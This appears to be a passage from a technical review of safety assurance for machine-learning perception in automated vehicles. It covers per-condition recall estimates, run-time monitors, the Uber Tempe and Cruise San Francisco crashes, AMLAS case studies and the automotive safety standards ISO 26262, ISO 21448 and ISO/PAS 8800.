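| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
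| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A team that saw only the pooled row would be very confident that the detector finds about 65% of people. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 45%, so the detector is probably much worse in these conditions. The interval treats the 22 people as independent, though some of them may have appeared in the same image.

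Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The expected recall was again 0.653, because the weights came from the same images, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate. By the formula above, this corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, which would make the margin of error four to five times as wide. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. For bicycles, cars and trucks, this ratio was between 15 and 25.

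The detector ran only on recorded images, never in a vehicle. Human annotators had marked every person in the images, so the misses were easy to count. A log from shadow mode has no such labels. The company would have to pay people to label a sample of it, or infer the misses from another sensor, which would mean assuming that the other sensor is right.

The method also needs to assign observations to the right situation. To test the effect of errors, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day observations into the counts for snowy nights and for fog at dawn or dusk. The estimates for both became too optimistic. The effect was moderate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data of their own, but even a small share of misplaced observations visibly changed the estimate for fog. They conclude that such errors mainly make the method behave like the pooled estimate and do not lead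 to false confidence.

By their own formulas, this seems too reassuring. If 1% of the clear-day observations, about 42 people, end up in the count for fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there rises from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate is wrong but looks more reliable. This can happen without any outright mistake. A vehicle that always assigns a 1% chance to fog on clear days would add 0.01 to that count for each person observed, which adds up to the same 42 observations.

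The base rate matters most where data are scarce. The test images contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, but the expected recall is still 0.33 because the base rate of 0.5 raises it. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, base rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give expected recalls of 0.22 and 0.28. A low base rate seems the better choice in a safety argument, since a high one credits a detector with recall in conditions where nobody has tested it.

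Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Ten features with two values each would give 1,024 situations, most of them with few observations. Old observations keep their full weight even if the detector's performance drifts. Every miss counts equally, as in plain recall. The method also does not account for situations that nobody has listed.

### Monitors that learn when perception is unreliable

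Estimates like these help engineers decide where a vehicle may drive, and a run-time monitor can make a similar decision during the drive. The seven-state monitor for the taxiing aircraft came from a proof about the controller, whereas other monitors are trained on data to recognize when a detector tends to fail.

Salvi and colleagues, who reused the stopped-car safety case for a camera detector, built such a monitor from 6,127 BDD100K images. They described each image by its weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and similar features, and recorded whether the detector made an error on it. An algorithm then grouped similar images and produced one rule per group, of the form "if conditions resemble this typical image, expect an error". The rules are fuzzy, so an image can partially belong to a group.

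The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to errors. One was dark city streets on clear nights, and the other was city streets on overcast days with particular brightness and contrast values. Engineers can read the rules and so turn them into written limits on where the vehicle may operate. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the ODD, which left 87% of their validation images.

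On those images they tested whether the monitor would catch the dangerous misses that remained, those of a stopped car in the vehicle's path. They compared it with other classifiers trained for the same job and with random guessing:

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses remaining | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
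| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |

All figures are shares of the images. The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted the drive unnecessarily, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. About one image in 200 still contained a dangerous miss after Salvi and colleagues had excluded the worst conditions, although they argue that little was then left to gain. The neural network caught most of these misses, but it also raised a false alarm in three-quarters of the images. None of the monitors would be much use as protection. A likely reason is that the features describe the whole image, while a miss often depends on the individual car. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the misses caught and remaining should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%.

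In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from a hazard, a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object. They draw a fault tree for this collision and attach to each branch the conditions that make it more likely, such as fog, poor light, a wet surface or high speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities whose initial values come from experts. During a drive, the car's sensors report the current conditions, and the network calculates how far to trust the pedestrian detector. The paper describes a proof of concept without field results, so it provides no evidence that the detector misses more pedestrians when the calculated confidence is low.

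Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used an algorithm to learn the car's operating limits from simulations. In heavy rain at speeds above 57 km/h, one learned rule allows the car to operate if visibility is at most 2.6 km but forbids it if visibility is better. The rule makes no physical sense and is probably an artifact of the simulated data. Anyone who reads it can see that something is wrong, which is a good argument for writing monitors' limits in readable form.

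### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system from Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and a human operator had been supervising the system for about 19 minutes, according to the *Highway Accident Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

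The sensors detected the woman in good time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the end. A test that only asks whether the detector found the object would have counted this as a success. But the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
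| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane.

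Uber's engineers had assumed that pedestrians would cross the road only near a crosswalk, so the software did not give them the goal of crossing anywhere else. This is the best-known false assumption in the case, but it was not sufficient to cause the failure. According to the NTSB, the software could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's speed and direction if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, and the prediction failed because the engineers had also relied on objects keeping their classification.

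Uber relied on the operator as the last safeguard. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited one second before responding, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause hard braking. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the software only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. In Tempe, it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before. Even without the one-second delay, it could not have reached full braking before the impact, because building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds.

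According to the NTSB, this design depended on the assumption that an attentive operator would recognise the hazard and take over in time. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from its system's known limitations.

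Writing these assumptions down would have exposed them, though this is an inference and not one of the NTSB's findings. The inference is strong for the crosswalk assumption. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered them, so people in the company knew the assumption was false. They could easily have challenged it if a written contract for the prediction software had stated that "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks." Uber might still have replied that the operator would deal with pedestrians who crossed elsewhere.

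Engineers could have tested the assumption of stable classifications on recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example requirement that an object be classified within one second and then keep its class. The data from this crash would have violated that requirement. Whether data from Uber's earlier drives would also have violated it depends on how often objects changed class on those drives.

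Writing down the assumption about the operator would have done little, because Uber's procedures already came close to stating it. They told operators to watch the road and keep their hands just above the steering wheel. Uber did not adequately check that operators did this. A camera in each car filmed them, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

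Crash records would not have revealed the danger. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, for a total of at most 560,000 miles. At a rate of 2 crashes per million miles, conventional vehicles would have about one crash over that distance. The city's records showed no injured pedestrians on this stretch of road in ten years. By contrast, counting the people who cross outside a crosswalk might take only days.

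Uber later changed all three parts of the design. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and brakes in an emergency without waiting. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash with software from September 2018. That version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 m and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber ran the test itself, and because the new software contained other improvements, the result cannot show how much each correction contributed.

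### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had the engineering consultancy Exponent investigate the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examine how the company had dealt with regulators. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, the law firm explicitly left the safety of the vehicles to others. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from both investigations and added his own criticism.

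The taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between the two, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. After the other car hit her, the taxi's tracker soon lost her and recognised her only intermittently. She re-entered the taxi's lane 6.6 m ahead of it. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided any contact, but the taxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

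The second mistake came after the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes the errors that Exponent identified. The system was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It mistook the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote assistance staff could assess the situation. It might have continued for 30 m if the woman's body had not made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault in the vehicle's motion.

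Exponent found no hardware or software failure. In the notation $D, S \models R$, the machine did what its specification S required, but the assumptions D were false. One of these was that tracking data from just before an impact show where the impact occurred. Koopman points out that such data are least reliable close to the vehicle, where its body blocks the lidar's view. The software also moved the car without establishing that nobody was underneath. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

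California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the DMV said the pullover had increased the risk of further injury. According to Cruise, the DMV also objected that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Companies must report such crashes, but regulators can use field evidence to check an assumption only if they receive all of it.

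A written list of assumptions probably would not have prevented the first impact. Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the system to track a pedestrian through such a collision. They might well have written "other road users do not collide with each other" and thought it reasonable, just as IEEE 2846 leaves out behaviour that is not reasonably foreseeable. Exponent noted, however, that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Koopman disputes that the event was beyond what a taxi should handle, because the taxi had been tracking both the pedestrian and the car that hit her.

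The inference is more convincing for the pullover. A condition such as "nobody is under the car when it moves off after a collision" is short and does not depend on how the person got there. Engineers who wrote it down would have had to specify which sensor checks it, and the lidar's blocked view would have been hard to overlook. Koopman proposes a safeguard that works even without such a sensor. If a pedestrian has probably been hit and the tracker has lost them, the car should stay where it is until a remote operator allows it to move.

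Investigators knew which assumption had failed, but a design team has to pick it out from a long list before any accident. The team would also have had a reason to keep the pullover, since a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another one. But the team could have limited the manoeuvre to cases in which the system knew where everyone was.

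## Case studies and surveys of engineering practice

Several published case studies show how engineers list the assumptions for a learned component before any accident occurs. The studies start with a safety requirement for the vehicle and end with the scores a neural network must reach to pass. Because they include their requirements, readers can check each step and find where an assumption was left out.

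### The six stages of AMLAS

Most of these studies come from the University of York, which developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS takes the system safety requirements as input and produces a safety case for the learned component while engineers are developing that component (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

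| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements apply to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into requirements for the model's performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect data for training, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one |
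| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that the developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it in the system and plan how to monitor it |

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks for the engineers to fill in. The notation has a separate symbol for assumptions. The pattern for stage 1 contains the assumption that the system safety process has identified the requirements for the component, so AMLAS cannot correct for a hazard that the earlier analysis missed. The hazard analysis missed one in a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users found that the system could recognise a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and the engineers had to reopen their analysis.

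In stage 6, engineers write a log of deployment assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs that the model will meet. If they trained the network with one library but the vehicle's computer needs a lighter one that stores its weights less precisely, they have to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's own hardware. The examples for the log omit the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision software needs, both of which the engineers use in stage 1. Both belong in the log, because changing either one changes what the detector must achieve.

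The University of York states on its website that a perfect assurance argument will never be possible at design time. It recommends monitoring in the field, partly to detect wrong assumptions about the environment.

### Three requirements for stop signs become one score

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a detector for stop signs. They suggest starting with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. Engineers then consider how many signs the vehicle will meet, how many frames the camera takes of each, and how well the vehicle brakes in bad conditions. The example arrives at three requirements:

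- The detector must find any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 m of the true one.

The example gives no values for speed, braking or frame rate, so nobody can recalculate the 80 m. With a one-second delay and the comfortable braking of the stopped-car example (2 m/s²), 80 m is enough for speeds up to about 58 km/h. Because the requirement does not state a speed, a team could reuse it for a faster vehicle without noticing that 80 m may be too short.

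In stage 2, a single requirement replaces all three: the mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. This loses information, because a detector that finds the sign in exactly 90% of frames and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, and they ask engineers to show that 0.90 satisfies the three original requirements. When they choose between candidate models in stage 4, they go back to missed and false detections, and a team that does this can manage without the mean average precision.

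The model must also reach 0.90 in different conditions. The example lists levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and degrees to which a sign is hidden or damaged. Together they give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that can occur. The example's images come from Germany, but the vehicle will drive in Britain, so the engineers remove signs that do not exist in Britain. The remaining images still show German roads. The traffic-light detector did far worse on American images than on German ones, which suggests that the country can matter a great deal.

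### From a duty to stop to an error of 50 centimetres

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applies a forerunner of AMLAS to a car that drives on British roads in daylight. The car has a Bosch stereo camera that takes 30 images per second.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
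| Detector | At 50 m, identify pedestrians on the crossing or within 1 m of it |
| Detector | Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 frames |
| Detector | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position |
| Labels in the data | Draw boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large in any dimension |

The last row follows from the one above it, because if an annotator's box cuts off an arm, testers could judge a detector to be accurate to within 50 cm when it is not.

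Gauerhof and colleagues give a reason for each number, although the reasons for the 1 in 5 and the 50 cm are judgements rather than calculations. They base the 50 m on a car that travels at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second under comfortable braking. Such a car stops in 25 m. The other 25 m would cover 1.5 s of reaction time, but the study does not mention any. The braking is also hard to call comfortable at 5.6 m/s², since the UN regulation on lane keeping treats anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency. At the 2 m/s² used in the stopped-car example, braking alone would take 69 m, so the detector would have to identify pedestrians from much farther away. Readers can find these problems only because the study states its braking assumption.

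The study also assumes that pedestrians cross the road only at the crossing. Uber's engineers assumed nearly the same thing in Tempe. The study states this assumption explicitly and uses it to keep a worked example simple, but anyone who reuses the requirements for a real car has to remove the assumption.

Gauerhof and colleagues then compared their requirements with JAAD, a public set of driving videos on which they had trained a detector. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they lack British crossing types such as the pelican crossing. They also show no fog, although the car is supposed to drive in it, and no running pedestrians, people with umbrellas or people with disabilities. The pedestrians lack variety in skin colour, and in most images they are much closer than 50 m. Testing the detector on this data set would not have revealed these gaps, because the test images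 have the same ones.

They measured the detector with the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over settings that produce few or many false alarms. For pedestrians who were fully visible, the results were:

| Height in the image | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 47% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7% |
| 400–600 pixels | 11% |

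The study does not convert pixels into metres. If the car's camera has a 50-degree horizontal field of view, an adult 50 m away is about 47 pixels tall, slightly below the smallest size group. The detector therefore probably performs worst at the distance the safety requirement specifies. Gauerhof and colleagues did not have the software to test sequences of frames, so it is unknown whether the detector misses more than 1 in 5 frames.

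### Keeping a car in its lane

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace a numerical limit down to a network. In its example, a car 1.8 m wide drives at 31 m/s (112 km/h) on an American highway with lanes 3.7 m wide. A network finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

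| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe drivable area with a probability below 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the lateral position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour |
| Perception | Do not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 s |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and an average squared position error below 0.66 m |

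Shahbeigi and colleagues add a layer of component requirements between the perception and network levels. Each requirement follows a fixed form and must include the context, the quantity measured, the threshold, the number of frames, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. The form lets authors see when they have left out an item, such as the number of frames. A table links every requirement to the paragraph that justifies it.

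The justifications are less complete than the table. To allow for errors that come in runs, the study assumes that the error probability p grows by 5% with each frame, and limits the probability of failure over 143 frames to 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. It concludes that p must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. It does not print the formula, but this product gives the same value:

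$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p\,(1.05)^i < 6\times10^{-10}$$

After about 75 frames, the factors in this product exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If they are capped at 1, p can be as high as 0.24, so this mistake makes the requirement too strict.

Another step probably makes it too lenient. The limit of 0.94 s corresponds to 94 frames elsewhere in the study, so the camera takes 100 frames per second and 143 frames last 1.43 s. An hour contains about 2,500 stretches of that length. If each is allowed to fail with a probability of 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, the allowed failure rate is 1.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, about 320 times the limit for perception.

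The final requirement is an accuracy of 0.889 instead of 0.973, which permits about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain this by "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" but give no details. Those mitigations are safety assumptions about the rest of the system, so omitting the details hides assumptions at the step the study was meant to make traceable.

The derivation of recall and precision returns to the stricter error rate of 0.027. It also limits the share of frames without a detected marking to 0.798, the 94th root of 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. Taking this root assumes that frames are independent, but the previous calculation assumed that errors make further errors more likely.

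The position requirement has a simpler fault. A network that is wrong by 0.8 m in every frame passes because its average squared error is 0.64 m², even though its error always exceeds the 0.66 m limit for perception.

The study is a short conference paper that leaves its full derivations to later work, which may close some of these gaps. Readers could find the gaps because the study writes out the steps from vehicle to network. A required recall of 0.91 would have looked reasonable if it had been stated without those steps.

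To handle changing conditions, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain (ODD) into partial domains. Engineers write the requirements for one partial domain, such as sunny weather, then add others, such as rain, until they have covered everything that affects the network. They record the attributes they leave out, such as air temperature, so others can dispute the decision.

### Fifty-eight requirements for Apollo

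The earlier case studies used invented vehicles, but *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assessed real software, version 7.0 of the open-source driving system Apollo, for use on 3.4 km of the A270, a Dutch highway. The assessors described this stretch of road, analysed the hazards, and used fault trees to turn safety goals for the vehicle into goals for its components. From these they wrote separate requirements for the traditional software and the machine-learning parts. Then they searched Apollo's design for a decision that would fulfil each requirement.

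Apollo fulfilled 38 of the 58 requirements. It met all the requirements for traditional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning.

The assessors examined the design but ran no driving tests. They counted a requirement as fulfilled if the design contained a suitable measure, even though that measure may work badly. Some requirements may be listed as unfulfilled only because the assessors found no trace of the measure in the public material. But missing documents alone do not easily explain the contrast between the two lists, since both kinds of software come from the same project. It seems more likely that Apollo's developers had decades of safety practice to draw on for ordinary software and very little for neural networks.

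### What engineers find difficult

Little has been published on how to specify safety requirements for machine-learning components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed this literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and cite 53 works, some of them on neighbouring subjects such as fairness. They do not explain how they searched, so a method missing from their survey may still exist. The survey is better evidence of what two specialists from the group behind AMLAS consider unsolved.

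Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that AMLAS, their own group's method, calls for safety requirements for the model but gives no detailed technique for writing them or judging whether they are sufficient. The same is true of SACE, York's method for the whole autonomous system, which supplies the requirements that AMLAS starts from. The survey found few concrete solutions for tracing requirements. One proposal connects six kinds of models in a matrix but does not explain why the connected elements belong together. Shahbeigi and Hawkins prefer "satisfaction arguments", written explanations of why the lower-level requirements are enough to fulfil the higher-level one. The lane-centring study would have needed such an argument for its accuracy of 0.889.

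Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, so the labels end up defining it, and even the same annotator can label the same item differently at different times. In one experiment in the survey, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average were only 81% consistent. Consistency is surely higher for a person in plain view, but somebody still has to decide whether a person on a scooter or behind a pram counts, and a detector's miss rate depends on those decisions. Partial specifications can help, for instance by describing a pedestrian's body as a wireframe with joints.

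The survey also draws on interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies about automotive perception. They had difficulty writing requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and descriptions of the ODD instead. They were unsure how detailed such a description should be, and the vehicle also needs a way to detect that it is leaving the ODD. They also had trouble breaking requirements down and tracing them. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the published case studies report the same difficulties.

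In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to lines of code, but a neural network has no such lines. In a later thesis, Gauerhof (2023) proposes a practical remedy, which is to link requirements explicitly to other products of development and revise the requirements continuously during development.

### Should every step be a deduction?

Specialists disagree about how strictly the steps of a safety case should follow from one another. The computer scientist John Rushby wants the inner steps, which lead from claims to other claims, to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. He allows uncertainty only in the outermost steps, which lead from evidence such as test results to a claim. Salay and colleagues take this approach in ISCaP, where the crash probability follows arithmetically from its parts. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer an informal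 argument in ordinary language, combined with an active search for reasons each claim might fail.

A deductive step is valuable because a critic can refute it with one counterexample. The detector with 90% recall and no false alarms refutes the step from three stop-sign requirements to one score, and the constant error of 0.8 m refutes the lane-centring requirement. Neither refutation requires data or driving experience. Such examples do not refute an argument that a good score only "supports" safety, and nobody can determine how much doubt that argument contains. Doubts also accumulate when an argument has many levels. In a deductive argument, all the doubts are in the premises and the evidence, where engineers can list them and decide which to measure.

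This clarity takes a lot of work. Salay and colleagues worked through only one of dozens of driving situations, each of which needs its own physics, simulation and test frames. A valid deduction also needs premises that people can leave out when they argue in ordinary language, such as that no other sequence of misperceptions can cause the crash. Such a premise is very hard to establish, even though it is easy to write down.

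Formal models can also inspire too much confidence. The calculated crash probability for the stopped car is about 700 times higher if misses are persistent rather than independent, yet the calculation is valid under either assumption. A manager who sees only the result can mistake it for a measurement and will not know that it depends mainly on an assumption about independence.

Bloomfield and colleagues' approach is strongest at finding false premises. Cruise's engineers could not have deduced from logic alone that another car might throw a pedestrian into their taxi's path. Somebody had to ask what could make the claim "the tracker knows where the pedestrian is" false. Drivers, accident investigators and annotators can all help answer such questions, but few of them could find a mistake in a contract written in temporal logic. Some important claims are also hard to formalise, such as the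 claim that the traffic lights in a data set represent those on the road.

But the search has no clear stopping point, and its result depends on who takes part. Uber's operators knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but this knowledge did not change the software. Plausible wording can also hide a bad inference in an informal argument. AMLAS is closer to informal argument because its patterns leave blanks for justifications in prose, and the step to a mean average precision of 0.90 shows that a bad inference can go unnoticed there.

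None of these studies applied both forms to the same system, so there is no direct evidence on which one finds more mistakes. They seem to find different mistakes, and a team can use both. Rushby and Bloomfield have worked together on a method, Assurance 2.0, that combines deductive steps with a search for reasons to doubt them. For a team with little money, checking the steps for counterexamples is the cheaper place to start, because the team can do it on paper before building a simulator or collecting data.

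## What safety standards require

A team that writes down its safety assumptions and derives its tests from them may be doing only what a standard requires, or much more. That depends on which of these the standard requires: written assumptions, a formal model, component test targets derived from system safety requirements, and checks on the assumptions after deployment.

Committees of engineers write most of these standards, and companies can in principle ignore them. Doing so is risky, because product laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art, and *What's Really Different with AI?* counts standards as part of it.

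ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which supplies vocabulary for all kinds of systems, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is true. It uses the term "assurance case" for what engineers also call an assurance argument or a safety case. An assurance case must be reasoned and auditable, and must support its main claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. An argument with unstated assumptions is therefore incomplete. However, assumptions written in plain English satisfy the definition, and it does not cover how to choose a test score.

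### Parts developed for an unknown car

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by how easily the people involved could still avoid that harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. At level D, the standard gives a target of fewer than 10<sup>-8</sup> random hardware failures per hour, but it gives no such target for software.

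Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car will contain it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier makes assumptions about the part's use and the rest of the car, writes the safety requirements the part would have under those assumptions, and develops the part to meet them. The carmaker must then confirm that the assumptions are true for the actual car. If they are not, either the supplier or the carmaker must make a change and analyse its consequences.

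The stopped-car derivation shows why this matters for a learned component. If a supplier assumes a speed limit of 40 km/h and a tracker that loses an object after nine misses, the pass mark for the detector's miss rate is 4.5%. If the carmaker's tracker loses objects after only five misses, the pass mark drops to 1.9%, and a detector that met the supplier's pass mark may not be good enough. A carmaker who receives only the 4.5% figure cannot notice this. If the supplier also states the nine-miss assumption, anyone who compares it with the carmaker's tracker will find the problem.

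Much like the contracts described earlier, this rule pairs the supplier's assumptions with its guarantee. Prose is sufficient, however, because ISO 26262 recommends formal notation for safety requirements but does not require it, even at level D.

The rule concerns the part's intended use and surroundings, but the assumption that a detector's misses are independent is about the part itself. A supplier could therefore follow the rule carefully and never tell the carmaker that the 4.5% depends on that assumption.

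### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 defines safety problems as deviations from specified behaviour, so it is a poor fit for dangerous errors that the specification allows. For example, if a detector's specification allows it to miss one pedestrian in ten, it can miss one who is crossing the road even though nothing has broken and it has not deviated from its specification.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills this gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains that the standard covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits on performance. A detector whose range is too short for its roads has a specification gap, and one that misses too many obstacles has a performance limit. An insufficiency becomes dangerous under a triggering condition, such as bad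 weather or an unusual-looking obstacle.

The standard sets out the work in a fixed order. Engineers first describe the system, its driving policy and its operational design domain (ODD), then identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for the risk. Next they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate how likely these are to cause each hazard. They test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. After judging the remaining risk, they can release the vehicle. Clause 13 requires them to keep looking for new problems during operation and to feed these back into the analysis.

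Much of this resembles the stopped-car derivation, which also began with an acceptable crash risk and worked towards the detector. But ISO 21448 leaves out the steps that the derivation needs. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the standard suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method. It also has no concept for a sequence of errors, so engineers cannot use its terms to distinguish a miss in one image from misses in many images in a row.

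Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a method for the missing steps. Engineers take an intended behaviour, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and apply guide words like "no", "less" and "more" to it. This gives a list of deviations, including interrupted, weak and unnecessarily hard braking. They inject each deviation into a model of the vehicle and the road to find how long or strong it must be to cause harm. Then they work backwards through the design to the error sequences that would produce a harmful deviation, much as the TaxiNet algorithm worked backwards from the error states. If the exact set of sequences is too hard to calculate, they use a larger one that includes some harmless sequences, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary. The result is a maximum rate for each dangerous pattern of errors, which testers can use as a target.

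The method also sorts the conditions in a scenario by what they affect, such as the camera image or the harm if the car fails to brake. Road friction affects the harm but not the image. An obstacle's colour can affect only the image, so engineers can leave it out when they calculate how severe a crash would be and include it only when they estimate how often the detector will miss the obstacle.

ISO 21448 does not require this method or any other formal model. A company can comply whether it calculates the dangerous error sequences or relies on its engineers' judgement.

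### Traceability without a method

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the specification for AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as one that produces its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition includes neural networks and some older expert systems, but excludes programs that only follow fixed rules.

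This standard comes closer than any other road-vehicle standard to requiring that engineers derive a component's targets from system requirements. It requires traceability from system-level safety to the safety of the AI component. But it assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards and written the system requirements, and it gives no specific method for getting from the system level to the component level. *What's Really Different with AI?* concludes that further work is needed to connect the two levels.

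The paper works through a small example in which an automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The vehicle could violate this goal by driving too fast to stop in time. The paper traces this to a gap in the specification, which left out the possibility that hidden areas contain pedestrians. The engineers therefore add hidden areas to the vehicle's model of the world and require the vehicle to respond to pedestrians who may be there. As a result, the learned component's training data must contain labelled hidden areas.

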